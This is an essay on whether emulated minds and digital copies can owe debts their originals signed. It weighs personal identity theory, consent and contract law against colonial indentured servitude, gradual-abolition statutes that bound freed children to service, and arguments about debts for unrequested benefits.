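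Debts make it easier to see which belief to give up. A lender who advanced $20,000 is owed only $20,000 in total, so what Lefty owes must depend on whether Righty exists and has paid. A court could divide the debt equally, or hold each man liable until the lender has recovered the full sum. Creation costs differ in that every copy needs its own machine, so that part of the bill grows with the number of copies.

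### The case against

Inherited debts seem fair in fission cases partly because both successors also inherit the benefits. With a creation debt, the copy often starts with the debt while the original keeps the benefits. The original may receive a fee for the scan, keep her house and savings, and own a share in the copy's future earnings. If the copy counts as having signed the loan, it also counts as having earned the savings, and it should have half of them. A lender is inconsistent if it treats the copy as the same person for the debt but as a stranger for the property.

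DataPacRat's invented courts disagree about which theory to use. Finland treats an em as a continuation of the person whose brain was scanned. In Canada, an em is born when it starts running and becomes an adult citizen only after running for at least eighteen years. Under the Finnish ruling, the original's signature would count as the copy's own, but the copy would presumably also have a claim to the original's property. Under the Canadian ruling, the copy would be a child with an adult's memories, so nobody could have signed away the wages it would earn as an adult.

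Contracts normally bind only the people who make them. Two parties can agree to give a third person a benefit, but they can't make her pay for it without her agreement. Parents are a partial exception because they decide many things for a young child, but a father cannot sell the labour his daughter will do as an adult. A copy of an adult can answer for itself as soon as it wakes up, so it has no childhood during which someone else needs to decide for it.

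If the copy is the same person as the signer, these objections no longer apply, but there is still a limit on what she can agree to. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting a person's choices is his freedom, and such a sale would end it. Mill also discussed, with some reservations, Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A woman can therefore take out an ordinary loan that her later self must repay, but she can't commit that self to work for a creditor forever.

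A permanent debt enforced by control over the debtor's work and hardware is thus not binding, whether the copy is the signer or someone new. A modest debt with an end date is probably binding if the copy is the signer but probably not if the copy is someone new, so the question of identity matters in practice for such debts.

Sebo argues in *The Just Soul* (2014) that two selves can share every psychological link and still owe each other justice, which requires them to commit jointly to fair rules and to bind each other only as far as enforcing those rules requires. Applied to copying, this gives the original some authority to sign for the copy, but only on terms that would be fair to both. The original might be allowed to take out a loan for the copy's own machine, especially if it also gave the copy some savings to start with, but it could not take out a loan that pays the original a fee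 and leaves the copy to repay it.

Signing an agreement for a future copy can be compared to writing an advance directive, in which a person decides in advance about her own medical care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* includes advance directives among the practical matters to which identity seems relevant. A directive takes effect when the patient can no longer decide, and she can revoke it while she is competent. A copy normally wakes up competent, so the comparison suggests that it should be able to withdraw from the agreement, even if the original had the right to sign.

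In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whether someone could retract a brain scan once the emulation was running as a separate individual. They note that volunteers for the Human Genome Project could not later remove their DNA from the public database. They want candidates to go through a long training period so that anyone with doubts can leave before the procedure. The foundation Carboncopies is also developing an ethics framework for brain emulation that covers patients' informed consent. These safeguards matter, but when there is a debt, the mind that wakes up needs the chance to withdraw at least as much as the person being scanned.

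### How the circumstances change the answer

The original's consent is most persuasive if she does not know which of the two she will be. Suppose a lottery after the scan decides who gets the house and who gets the debt. If signing brings the free one a gain g and imposes a burden b on each of n copies, a self-interested signer with an equal chance of being any of them should agree only if

g > nb.

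If she is certain to stay free and cares only about herself, she will agree whenever g is above zero, even if it is only a dollar. With ten copies and a burden of $30,000 each, a signer who faces the lottery would want more than $300,000.

A lottery is not a complete defence, since a reckless person might accept terrible odds and the loser would still have to live with the result. It would also be hard to arrange honestly. An original who leaves the clinic in her own body knows at once which one she is, so the lottery must be able to transfer her savings to the copy.

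Hanson's contract lawyer knows that she will be the one who keeps her possessions, so she does not face a lottery. Parfit's nearest example is the Branch Line case, in which a machine makes a replica and leaves the original in place. According to *Fission, sameness, and survival*, Parfit's definitions imply that relation R holds across the two branches as well as along each of them. The original would then have reason to care about the copy's debt as her own, even after they had parted. But the article presents this result as a problem for Parfit's argument, and most people in the lawyer's position would probably see the debt as the copy's, since the copy's wages were paying the lender.

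The lawyer could give her consent more weight by guaranteeing the loan. If the copy failed to pay, the lender would collect from the lawyer, who did sign. She would then have a financial reason to reject a debt the copy could not afford, and the lender would have less reason to pressure the copy. If she refused to guarantee the loan, that would suggest she thought it was risky.

An old snapshot weakens the argument in another way. If the engineers made the scan before the original signed, the copy has no memory of agreeing, as with LoadBear. Lewis's idea of two people sharing one body doesn't apply here, because the copy had already branched off when the original signed. If the original signed first but nobody runs the scan for twenty years, the copy remembers signing, but its skills may have become worthless and the law may have changed. A loan that looked safe when a LoadBear could earn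 $2 an hour would look much riskier once he could earn only about a tenth of that. Permission to start new copies should therefore expire unless the original renews it after seeing current wages and prices.

Debt can also multiply when copies are copied. The narrator of the *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* is LoadBear.1.1.3.15, the fifteenth copy of the third copy of the first copy of the first copy. If each new copy inherited all of an unpaid $20,000 loan, ten rounds of doubling would produce 1,024 debtors who together owed more than $20 million. A cap on the total the lender can recover keeps the old loan from growing, while still letting each new copy owe for its own machine.

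An indebted copy that agrees to further copying is better informed than the first original was, because it knows from experience what the debt is like. But its creditor may control the machine it runs on, and a debtor who fears deletion may agree to almost anything. Each later copy will remember agreeing, and may also remember being afraid.

### When lenders can choose the signer

A lender can fill a thousand jobs with copies of one willing person. If one person in 100,000 would agree to a lifelong debt that left nothing for savings, a search of a million people would find about ten, and copies of any one of them could fill every job. So the terms could become much worse even if every original signed willingly.

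In "Lena", Acevedo's scan falls out of favour in the 2040s when other scans become available, some from people who put fewer restrictions on distribution and some from people who never agreed at all. LoadBear takes advantage of the same kind of competition. DataPacRat's notes describe him as a latecomer who can't afford the training that established clans have, so he offers himself cheaply. He also unusually prefers his own company, and the licence advertises him for isolated jobs that would drive more sociable ems insane. LoadBears who have been through humiliating indentures usually share tips when they meet.

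People would sign harsh terms for different reasons. Some would be content with the life on offer, and their copies probably would be too. Others don't care what happens to the copy. Still others need the fee badly, as many colonial servants needed the passage. The lottery helps distinguish the first two groups, because someone who would sign only because he doesn't care about the copy will refuse if he might have to be the copy. It doesn't screen out the desperate, who may accept the risk because they need the money.

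Screening by a public body would not automatically protect the copies. Feygin and colleagues, who are concerned with human safety, want the first donor to be somewhat passive and averse to conflict. A lender might look for the same traits because a copy with them would be less likely to complain. Feygin and colleagues also want donors to be at least 21, and would exclude the research team and their families because of the pressure to volunteer. Those rules protect the donor, but a passive 30-year-old with no connection to the laboratory could still sign his copies up for a ruinous loan.

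If lenders can choose who signs, the signature cannot make the terms fair. The law would have to set minimum terms that no original could waive, including a cap on the debt and enough income to keep the copy running. The copy would also need to confirm the loan after it woke up, with somewhere else to run if it refused. Otherwise, it would have to choose between paying and being switched off. The risk of refusal would lead lenders to charge more and discourage them from making copies likely to object.

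A mind that a developer trains from scratch is not a copy of anyone. Thousands of people may have written the text it learned from, but it does not continue any of their lives, and none of them can sign for it. Once it exists, it could agree to terms for later copies of itself, and the arguments about fission and old snapshots would apply to those copies. But only the developer would have signed for the cost of the first training run.

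## Colonial indentures: term limits, freedom dues and enforcement

Most indentured servants in colonial America signed their own indentures, unlike a digital copy created in debt. *The Right of Petition* (Righi, 2010) cites estimates that half to two-thirds of white migrants to the Chesapeake colonies of Virginia and Maryland paid for their passage with an indenture.

### How the contract worked

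*The Market Evaluation of Human Capital* (Galenson, 1981) describes two markets joined by a merchant. In an English port, a migrant signed an indenture, a contract to work in a named colony for a set number of years, for the merchant or anyone to whom the merchant passed the contract. The merchant paid for his passage. According to the American Philosophical Society's *What is Indentured Servitude?*, when the ship arrived, the merchant's agent or the captain sold the contract to a planter or farmer, usually the highest bidder. The buyer had to feed and house the servant and give him freedom dues at the end of the term. The buyer could also sell the remaining years to a new master at any time, without asking the servant.

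A redemptioner sailed without signing an indenture and promised to pay the fare after landing. This arrangement was most common among German migrants to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. Galenson's *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984) explains that the passenger had two weeks to find the money. If he failed, he signed an indenture whose term depended on how much he owed, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Indentured Servitude*. About half of the single German men who reached Philadelphia between 1785 and 1804 became servants, compared with about a third of the married adults.

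Redemptioners could meet a buyer before agreeing to work for him, but they had to bargain on a ship they could not leave until someone paid for their passage. Gottlieb Mittelberger, whose account the Center for History and New Media reproduces, describes buyers who came aboard, picked out healthy passengers and negotiated how many years they would serve. He thought many of the sick might have recovered if they could have paid and left at once.

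Merchants charged about £6 for the crossing in the early seventeenth century and £5 later. An unskilled worker in England earned £10 to £15 a year, so the fare was roughly half a year's wages. Recruiting and other expenses could bring the full cost of delivering a servant to £10.

Repayment took years because most of a servant's work paid for his own upkeep. Farley Grubb's *Does Bound Labour Have To Be Coerced Labour?* (1997) estimates that for German servants in Pennsylvania, food, shelter and other living expenses took 80 per cent of each year's work and freedom dues took 7 per cent. That left 13 per cent for the passage, or about half a year's work over four years.

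An indentured servant who came into money had no automatic right to leave early, because he owed years of work and not, like an ordinary debtor, a sum he could repay. If he inherited £10 in the first year of a four-year term, his master could still hold him to the other three.

### What set the length of the term

Merchants charged everyone the same fare, so all servants started with about the same debt. If employers competed for them, the more productive ones should have served shorter terms. Galenson tested this on two collections of contracts that English courts had registered, covering 812 people in Middlesex in 1683–84 and 3,187 in London in 1718–59. Adults normally served four years, so he focused on servants under 21, whose terms varied more. His estimates for the London contracts imply roughly the following terms for young men.

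| Age at signing | Term without a trade | Term with a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 16 | 6.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 17 | 5.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 18 | 5.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 19 | 5.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 20 | 4.8 years | 4.7 years |

Literacy also shortened the term. In the 1680s, when only about a third of servants could sign their names, those who could sign served about seven months less than otherwise similar servants who could not. By the eighteenth century, two-thirds could sign and the difference was only a month. Women younger than about 18 served shorter terms than men of the same age.

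Terms also varied by destination. Servants who went to Jamaica or Antigua served three to five months less than those who went to Pennsylvania, while those who went to Maryland served nearly four months more. Planters in the sugar islands had to offer shorter terms because servants there were more likely to die and had poorer prospects if they survived. Planters could afford this because labour on the islands produced more. Terms for the West Indies fell by about five months when the price of sugar rose from its lowest to its highest.

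Planters seem to have paid a similar price for every contract and adjusted the number of years. If they had simply taken as much labour as they could get, they would have had no reason to release a blacksmith before a labourer. With a debt of £10 and interest at 10 per cent, a servant who produced £2.01 a year beyond his keep would need 7.2 years to repay it, and one who produced £2.71 would need 4.8. These match the terms in the table for unskilled servants aged 15 and 20, but the match is little evidence of similar prices, because Galenson calculated the yearly surpluses from the terms by assuming that all contracts cost the same.

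Sales records are a more independent test, though few survive. Galenson knew of accounts from only two auctions of English servants, held in Virginia and Barbados around 1637. The typical price at both was 500 pounds of tobacco, for men and women alike. Two free passengers on the ship to Virginia had each paid 450 pounds of tobacco, so buyers paid a little more than the fare.

The adjustment rarely brought terms below four years, even for skilled adults who could have repaid the passage sooner. Employers sometimes gave such servants wages or a lump sum instead of a shorter term, but only a small share of the contracts record this. James Corss, a 22-year-old accountant who went to Antigua in 1759, complained that four years was too long, and the man who sent him there promised to excuse him from the last year.

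People who arrived without a written contract did worse. In Virginia a court judged their age, and anyone under nineteen had to serve until 24, according to the eighteenth-century account in Teaching American History's *Of the Servants and Slaves in Virginia*. A fifteen-year-old would owe nine years instead of about seven. The historian Philip Bruce, in a text on Dinsmore Documentation, writes that Virginia once imposed longer terms on foreigners but gave this up because it discouraged them from coming. Children who owed service from birth under later statutes did not have the protection of being able to stay away.

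### Freedom dues

Each colony set its own dues. In Virginia, masters usually gave three barrels of corn and a suit of clothes, according to *Tobacco and Labor*, and most servants freed after 1616 received no land. For much of the seventeenth century, Maryland's dues included a right to fifty acres, although the servant had to pay for the survey. In 1675, the council and assembly of Barbados complained to the king that few English servants would come because the island had "noe Lands to give them".

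Servants paid for these dues with their own work. On Grubb's figures, a fifth of the value of each year's labour was left after living expenses, and about a third of that surplus went towards the dues. If the whole surplus had gone towards the passage, a four-year term would have lasted about two years and seven months, ignoring interest. The dues were compulsory savings. One historian thinks colonies required them so that freed servants would not need public support. They also gave servants a reason to stay, since runaways lost them.

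Near the end of the term, a master had the opposite incentive, because he had already received nearly all of the servant's work and could save money by refusing to pay her dues or finding a reason to keep her longer. In York County, Virginia, Mary Clark petitioned the court after Richard Hurst withheld her dues, and she won 35 shillings. Righi discusses research on Maryland by Christine Daniels, who found that unpaid dues were among the most common reasons for servants to sue, along with being kept past the end of the term and not receiving promised training. Nobody knows how often masters failed to pay, because many servants with a good claim may never have gone to court.

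Judges in Britain sent large numbers of convicts to the Chesapeake after 1718. These convicts at first had the same right to freedom dues as other servants, but Virginia's legislature had taken that right away by 1753.

### Enforcement

Indentured servitude derived partly from apprenticeship but was more coercive, and Grubb explains the difference by when servants and apprentices received what they were promised. An indentured servant received passage before doing any work, and so had good reason to leave soon after landing. An English apprentice's family often paid the master at the start, which gave the boy a reason to stay for the training. Masters also generally could not resell apprentices.

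Servants had only a weak incentive to stay, so colonial legislatures set severe penalties for running away. A Virginia law of 1643 made runaways serve double the time they had been away and ordered second offenders to be branded with the letter R, according to Dangerous Harbor's *Decoding the Records*. Maryland at first allowed courts to hang runaways. From 1666 it instead added ten days of service for each day of absence, so a month away could add about ten months of service.

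Running away turned one servant's limited term into slavery. In 1640, three men fled from Hugh Gwyn's plantation in Virginia to Maryland. According to *General Court Responds to Runaway Servants and Slaves*, the court sentenced each of them to thirty lashes. The two Europeans also had to serve several extra years, but John Punch, who was Black, had to serve for the rest of his life.

Servants could not marry during the term. A woman who had a child owed her master extra time for the lost work, and a father who could not pay for the child's upkeep might have to serve longer too. Jane Tomson, a servant in York County, owed an extra year after giving birth. According to a Macmillan textbook, the usual penalty was two years and a fine.

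Servants could also enforce their rights in court. In the York County records for 1698–1720 and 1732–37, Righi found that servants won 24 of the 29 petitions they brought for which the verdict is known. Daniels found a similar success rate of 86.5 per cent in two Maryland counties, although it fell to 57.9 per cent between 1671 and 1689, when servants had lost some of the courts' trust.

But York County's servants brought only 34 petitions in those years, while masters brought 51 and won every one with a recorded decision. A servant who complained might have to go back to the same household, so many with the worst masters may have said nothing. Servants' high success rate shows that the courts took their claims seriously, but most servants may still have been unable to make them safely.

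Lois Green Carr and Russell Menard, whom Righi cites, estimate that perhaps 40 per cent of the servants who came to the Chesapeake in the mid-seventeenth century died before their terms ended. If these deaths were spread evenly over a four-year term, a planter would receive about 3.2 years of work per contract on average. Planters would therefore pay less for each contract, and merchants would need to ask every servant for more years, so the survivors would repay part of the cost of those who died.

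### Why the Atlantic system faded, and what followed in India

On the plantations, slavery largely replaced indentured servitude. Galenson (1981) attributes this to a change in relative costs, which led planters to replace first their unskilled servants and later their skilled ones with enslaved workers. Servants still came to other colonies, but by about 1830 the fare from Britain to the United States had fallen considerably and European incomes had risen, so more migrants could pay their own fares.

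American employers tried to revive contract labour after 1864, when a new law let immigrants pledge up to a year's wages for their passage. The revival had little success, partly because suing a worker who left was expensive. Later law barred employers from compelling people to work off their debts. *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* assumes that migrants strongly preferred to save up for the passage and travel as free people. If that is right, most servants accepted the loss of freedom because they had no other way to pay.

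Indentured labour returned on a large scale after Britain abolished slavery in its colonies in 1834 and sugar planters looked for new workers. Recruiters took Indians first to Mauritius and then to the Caribbean and elsewhere, usually on five-year contracts. Workers who missed work or failed to finish their tasks could be fined or imprisoned as well as lose wages. Instead of freedom dues, many contracts promised a passage home, often only after ten years in the colony, though many workers chose to stay. About 775,000 indentured Indians and Chinese went to the West Indies and South America in the nineteenth century, and the system remained legal until 1917.

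### A working credit market or a system of abuse?

Economists have good evidence that the market worked when indentures were sold. Galenson's results support this, as does *Indentured Servitude*, a study of Philadelphia in 1771–1773, which finds that the trade there had many features of a rational labour and capital market and helped people pay for migration and education. An English labourer with no savings could serve for four years in exchange for a move he could not otherwise have afforded. In seventeenth-century Maryland, some former servants became landowners and even judges.

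But these studies rely on recorded contracts, which leave out many of the people who had the least choice. Kidnapping people to send them to the Caribbean was common enough to have its own word, "Barbadosized". English courts registered contracts partly to protect servants from kidnappers and partly to protect merchants from false accusations. The people in Galenson's samples were therefore among those most likely to have agreed to their contracts.

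A competitive price for a contract is also weak evidence of how masters behaved after buying it. The historian Michael Kennedy studied newspaper advertisements for runaways in the middle colonies and Maryland. Righi reports that descriptions of servants in chains or shackles rose by 213 per cent from the 1750s to the 1760s, and descriptions of whipped or beaten servants by 83 per cent. These advertisements show that many masters were willing to admit in print that they had chained or beaten someone. The figures do not measure how many masters were violent, because runaways were not typical servants and the total number of advertisements also grew.

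The price could also leave the weakest debtors with no protection. Catherine Biesman was living in a Philadelphia almshouse before she became a servant in 1771 on a 26-year contract. The American Philosophical Society's *Length of Indenture* notes that the record describes her as "mulatto" and that people of colour often had to serve longer. Her age is unknown, so the term may have included part of her childhood. Her contract passed from one master to another and back.

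The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different stages of the contract. Competition often secured a term of reasonable length for servants who could refuse to sign, but it protected them much less after the sale, because they could no longer choose to work for someone else.

### A fixed term for a copy

Under a fixed term, the creditor bears the risk that the copy's wages will fall. Creditors would ask for longer terms to offset this risk, as colonial creditors did when servants were likely to die.

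Competition could keep that number down only if the copy could compare offers. A servant in an English port could choose another merchant or stay at home, but a copy does not exist until after its original has signed. One remedy, modelled on the redemptioner's two weeks, would be to let a new copy run for a fortnight on a machine its creditor does not control, with its running costs paid, while it looks for a better offer. If it had to bargain on the creditor's machine, it would be in much the same position as the passengers Mittelberger described.

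Penalties could also delay the end date. In the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, uploaded refugees work to earn new bodies. According to a rulebook passage in fellowhoodlum's forum thread *Price of infomorph refugees*, most contracts are for five to twenty years but typically last eight to twenty-five. Colonial law similarly extended servants' terms for absence and pregnancy. A copy's contract would need a maximum length that includes all penalties, and a court should decide on any extension.

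When a servant died, the planter lost the rest of the term. A creditor with an old backup of a digital mind could restart a copy from its first day and demand the same years again, which no colonial master could do. The copy would not remember having worked those years. The term would therefore have to count all the work done since the contract began, and someone other than the creditor would have to keep the record.

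Resale would also be riskier for a copy than for a servant. Either might end up with a crueller master, but a copy's new owner could also change how fast it runs or cut off its contact with the outside world. The original conditions should bind every later buyer, and the copy should be able to refuse a transfer that would remove its protections.

Freedom dues would be useful to a copy that needs money for hardware and power on its first free day, but funding them the colonial way, through a longer term, would leave it worse off. The mind in the earlier example could clear its $100,000 loan, at 5 per cent interest, in about fourteen years by paying $10,000 a year. If it saved the same share of that $10,000 for dues as Grubb's German servants did, it would pay the creditor only $6,500 a year and need about thirty years. It would leave with around $105,000, before interest on its savings. If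 it had left after fourteen years and kept earning the same wage, it could have saved about $160,000 by the same date. The copy would do better if its creator set the dues aside at the start, in an account the creditor could not touch.

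## Children bound to repay their upbringing under gradual abolition

The closest human precedent for being born in debt comes from laws that ended slavery gradually. In several northern American states, and later in Brazil, lawmakers declared the future children of enslaved women free but made them work for their mother's owner into adulthood. These children owed service from birth, whereas most colonial indentured servants had signed contracts to work in exchange for their passage.

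### What the statutes required

The Pennsylvania General Assembly passed the first such statute, *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, in March 1780. New York's legislature passed an act with the same title in 1799, as did New Jersey's in 1804. Brazil's General Assembly passed *The Rio Branco Law* in 1871.

| Law | Service ends at | If the owner did not want the service | What the child got at the end |
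|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | 28 | Poor-law officials apprenticed the child, up to age 28 | The freedom dues of a four-year servant |
| New York, 1799 | 28 for men, 25 for women | The state paid up to $3.50 a month until officials bound the child out | No dues named |
| New Jersey, 1804 | 25 for men, 21 for women | The state paid up to $3 a month until officials bound the child out | No dues named |
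| Brazil, 1871 | 21 | The state took the child at eight and gave the owner 600 milréis in bonds | No dues from the owner |

A child bound under Pennsylvania's gradual abolition act served on the same conditions as someone who had signed an indenture for four years. Masters could punish both in the same ways, and both could seek relief from ill-treatment and claim freedom dues. These dues could include tools of the trade, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission. A person freed at 28 might have worked for twenty years but was entitled only to the dues the law considered fair for four years of service.

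The same act limited Black adults to contracts of at most seven years, because the assembly feared that owners would evade abolition by binding people for "long and unreasonable terms". Children could still be required to serve until they were 28, though they had agreed to nothing.

Children could also remain bound by this debt after their mother was freed. A New Jersey family record, reproduced in New Jersey Women's History's *The Manumission of Ann and Rufus Johnson*, gives the date each child would be free. Matilda Johnson, born in June 1825, had to wait until June 1846, and a boy born in March 1823 had to wait until March 1848. Their owner had freed Ann and Rufus, evidently the children's parents, in 1828.

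It was also unclear whether the debt would stop at one generation, since many women had children before they turned 28. In *Miller v. Dwilling* (1826), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered whether these children were bound too. According to *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin 1973), the judges reasoned that if they were, the legislature would have replaced slavery for life with a servitude that might continue to the end of the world. They held that the children were free. The same limit would stop an indebted copy from passing its debt to further copies.

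### Service as payment for rearing

The American acts tie the child's service to the cost of its upbringing, though they do not call it repayment. In New York and New Jersey, an owner could give up his right to a child's labour within a year of its birth, and his duty to support the child then ended at its first birthday. Otherwise he kept that right and had to support the child until the term of service ended. An early draft of Pennsylvania's bill would have freed women at 18 and men at 21. The age was later raised to 28, which gave owners several years of adult labour to offset the cost of raising the child.

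Brazil made the exchange more explicit. The owner had to rear the child to the age of eight and could then choose between 600 milréis in state bonds and the child's work until 21. An owner who made no choice within thirty days got the work. The bonds paid 6 per cent a year and expired after thirty years. If, as the wording suggests, the state never repaid the principal, the owner received 36 milréis a year for thirty years, which has a present value of about 496 milréis at 6 per cent interest. Few owners took the bonds. When Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, the oldest of these children were 16, so none had served a full term.

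A Brazilian child, or anyone acting on the child's behalf, could also buy out the remaining years of service. Unless the parties agreed on a different price, it was the value of the services still due. A strong or skilled child would therefore have had to pay more for release than a sickly one, even if both had cost the same to raise. A rule meant only to repay the owner's expenses would have based the price on those expenses, minus the value of the work already done.

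The price of freedom could exceed the market value of the labour. *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* (Bodenhorn, 2010) cites a study of Louisiana in which slaves who bought their own freedom paid on average 19 per cent more than the market price. It also describes brokers in Maryland who bought a slave from his owner, worked him hard for an agreed term and then freed him. This let the slave change creditors, but he could be sold again if he failed to work as promised.

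Politics explains the terms of service at least as well as repayment does. According to the New York State Archives' *An Act for the gradual abolition of slavery*, the state's leaders hoped to appease slave owners by delaying the loss of labour. In 1817, *An Act Relative to Slaves and Servants* shortened the term for children born from then on, so that it ended at age 21. This was up to seven years less than under the 1799 law, though the cost of raising a child had not fallen to match.

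### Philanthropy at bargain prices

The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman asked how much abolition had cost the owners. They published their answer in 1974 in an article called "Philanthropy at Bargain Prices", and the notes to their book of the same year set out the method. Fogel and Engerman (1974), in *Time on the Cross*, treat the price of a slave as the present value of what an owner expected to gain from her. In simplified form, the price at age x is the sum, over each future year t, of

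p × y / (1 + i)^t,

where p is the chance that she is still alive in that year, y is what her work brings in beyond her keep, and i is the interest rate. For a woman, the price also includes the expected value of her children.

For a newborn, the first terms of the sum are negative. In earlier work that Goldin cites, Fogel and Engerman found that girls began to earn more than their yearly keep at about seven and a half and boys at about eight and a half. The children's later work had to make up for the early losses, with interest. Using data from the Old South around 1850, Fogel and Engerman put the break-even age for boys at 26, so an owner who freed a young man at that age had, on average, recovered everything he had spent on him.

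The acts did not free anyone already alive, so they took nothing from the owners of enslaved men. The owners of women lost the value of future children, which made up about 10 per cent of a woman's price on average. Women accounted for about 43 per cent of the value of all slaves, so a law that freed children exactly at the break-even age would cost owners 10 per cent of 43 per cent, or 4.3 per cent of their total holdings. Fogel and Engerman also report Ronald Fielding's estimates of the loss under the actual statutes: 3.7 per cent in Pennsylvania, 4.3 per cent in New York and 6.2 per cent in New Jersey, where children went free earliest.

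On these figures, owners kept between 94 and 96 per cent of the value of the people they held, through the labour of adults whom the laws left in slavery and of children with decades to serve. If the cost of abolition is the value of the owners' property, the enslaved and their children bore well over nine-tenths of it.

Goldin reads the ages of freedom in New York and New Jersey as an attempt to make the owner's expected profit on a newborn close to zero. If children went free too early, owners would lose money on them and abandon them to the state. On this reading, lawmakers chose the earliest age at which an owner would still find it worthwhile to keep the child, which was not necessarily a fair age. The lower ages for women fit this interpretation, since girls earned more than boys until about 19.

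### How firm is the figure of 26?

Fogel and Engerman considered Fielding's estimates upper limits. Demand for slaves grew slowly in the 1790s, so a newborn may have had no value to an owner, and freeing the child at 26 would then have cost him nothing. They also note that an owner who would lose a worker at 28 had reason to work her harder and spend less on her health, since he would not bear the consequences.

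The break-even age also depends heavily on interest. As an invented example, suppose a child costs $20 a year until age eight and then brings in $28 a year more than its keep costs.

| Yearly interest | Owed at age eight | Age at which the debt is clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | $160 | about 14 |
| 5 per cent | $191 | about 16 and a half |
| 10 per cent | $229 | about 26 |

Goldin used a rate of 10 per cent because that was roughly the return on owning slaves. At that rate, the child in the example works twelve extra years to pay the interest. The owner recovers his expenses and earns as much as he would have by investing the money in other slaves, which is hard to justify as the price of a child's food and clothing.

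Early deaths lengthen the term further. Fogel and Engerman's method averages over everyone born, including the many who died before they could work, so the survivors had to cover what the owner spent on those who did not survive. Surviving colonial servants also covered the cost of the dead, but over a term of about four years. Fogel and Engerman cite an estimate that enslaved Americans in 1850 had a life expectancy of little more than 35 years.

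Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross* estimated that owners kept about a tenth of what a field hand produced over a lifetime. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later put the share at more than half. If owners kept that much from each year's work, children would have paid for their upbringing well before age 26.

A more basic objection is that the owner's money came largely from enslaved people's work, including that of the child's parents. A mother who grew the family's corn, cooked it and nursed the baby had already supplied much of what the owner later counted as his expense. If she had been paid for her work, she could have raised the child herself and there would have been no debt. A company would be in a similar position if it used money from the unpaid work of earlier copies to create new ones and then billed the new copies.

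### Sale out of state

An owner could avoid even a small loss by selling people in the South, where slavery continued. Fogel and Engerman report that New York's Black population grew by an average of 24.6 per cent a decade from 1790 to 1810, then shrank by 2.4 per cent between 1810 and 1820. In the South, growth slowed only from 33.5 to 30 per cent over the same periods. They conclude that slavery declined in the North in substantial part because owners sold people at a profit rather than freeing them.

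Goldin's figures support the same conclusion but are less reliable. New York had 20,343 slaves in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. Growth of 20 per cent a decade would have raised the number to about 29,300, so she counts 19,205 people whom owners had freed, abandoned as children or smuggled south. But nearly half of that total comes from the assumed growth, and children born in those years were not legally slaves. The fall in the total Black population is better evidence, because it does not depend on how the census classed the children.

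Census totals don't distinguish people who were sold from those who left freely. The historian Edgar McManus, quoted in Newsday, thought that few left by choice and that "kidnapers and illegal traders" were responsible for most of the exodus. He also calculated that smuggling an able-bodied slave south brought a profit of £40 after shipping and other costs. In 1788, Pennsylvania made it illegal for owners to evade gradual abolition by taking pregnant women out of the state so that their children would be born slaves.

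A right to freedom at 28 did little to protect someone whose creditor could take her somewhere no court would enforce it. Moving a digital mind abroad would take only a file transfer, so a term limit would need a ban on moving debtors abroad and a public register of debtors. The northern states required owners to register the children, but for most owners the penalty for not doing so was small. In New York it was $5, plus $1 for each month of delay.

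### Unrequested benefits

Even with perfect enforcement and a fair price, it is unclear why a child should owe anything for its upbringing. Courts in England and the United States start from the rule that people need not pay for benefits they did not request. In *Taylor v Laird* (1856), the English judge Sir Frederick Pollock asked what a man can do but put on his shoes after someone else has cleaned them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) explains the rule as a bar on forced exchange, because a court should not make an innocent person pay for something she should have been free to refuse.

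The law makes exceptions when the recipient cannot be asked. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), surgeons in Arkansas operated on an unconscious man after a streetcar accident. He died without waking, and the state's Supreme Court held that they could charge his estate a reasonable fee, but that his wealth was irrelevant to the amount. A child can also be liable for the reasonable price of necessities such as food and clothing, although it is too young to make a binding contract for most other things.

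A creditor could argue that rearing a child, or starting a digital mind, is like the surgeons' work because the recipient needs the service, cannot be asked and would very probably say yes. But the surgeons had not caused the accident. If a man pushes someone into a river and pulls her out, he has no claim to a reward for the rescue. Parents are responsible for their child's needs, so they cannot bill the child for necessities when it turns 18. A slave owner had even less of a claim, since he had taken away the mother's means of supporting the child.

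In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick raises a moral objection to charging people for benefits they did not request. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to run it with music, news and stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it, and after 138 days it is your turn. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day, because other people cannot put you in their debt by deciding to do something you happen to like. If they could, someone could throw books into your house and demand payment for them.

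Nozick was arguing against a principle of fairness, defended by H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls, under which people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their part. George Klosko, another defender of the principle, replied that Nozick's examples involve things people can easily do without. Klosko thinks people can owe a fair share for indispensable benefits, such as national defence, even if they never sought them. An upbringing is indispensable, but his argument applies to schemes in which everyone benefits from everyone else's contributions, and a child reared by one household has no such relationship with its creditor. If being brought up creates a duty of fairness, one natural way to meet it is to help bring up the next generation, as most people do through taxes or as parents.

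### Filial debt

Jane English went further in "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979) and answered that they owe nothing, though they may still have duties to their parents. She reserved "owing" for favours, which one person does at another's request. If Max asks his neighbour Nina to collect his mail while he is away, he ought to do the same for her later. Parents' sacrifices are usually voluntary, and English compared the resulting relationship to friendship, in which people help each other according to need and ability without tracking who owes what. A daughter does not have to do more for her parents because her childhood was expensive, and her duties of friendship end if the friendship does.

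Many people find this too weak, especially when a grown child loses interest in loving parents. Aristotle compared a son to a debtor who can never fully repay his father and so may not disown him. In the *Analects*, Confucius defends three years of mourning for a parent by pointing out that parents carry a child in their arms for its first three years. Neither thought a child had to ask for its upbringing in order to owe something for it.

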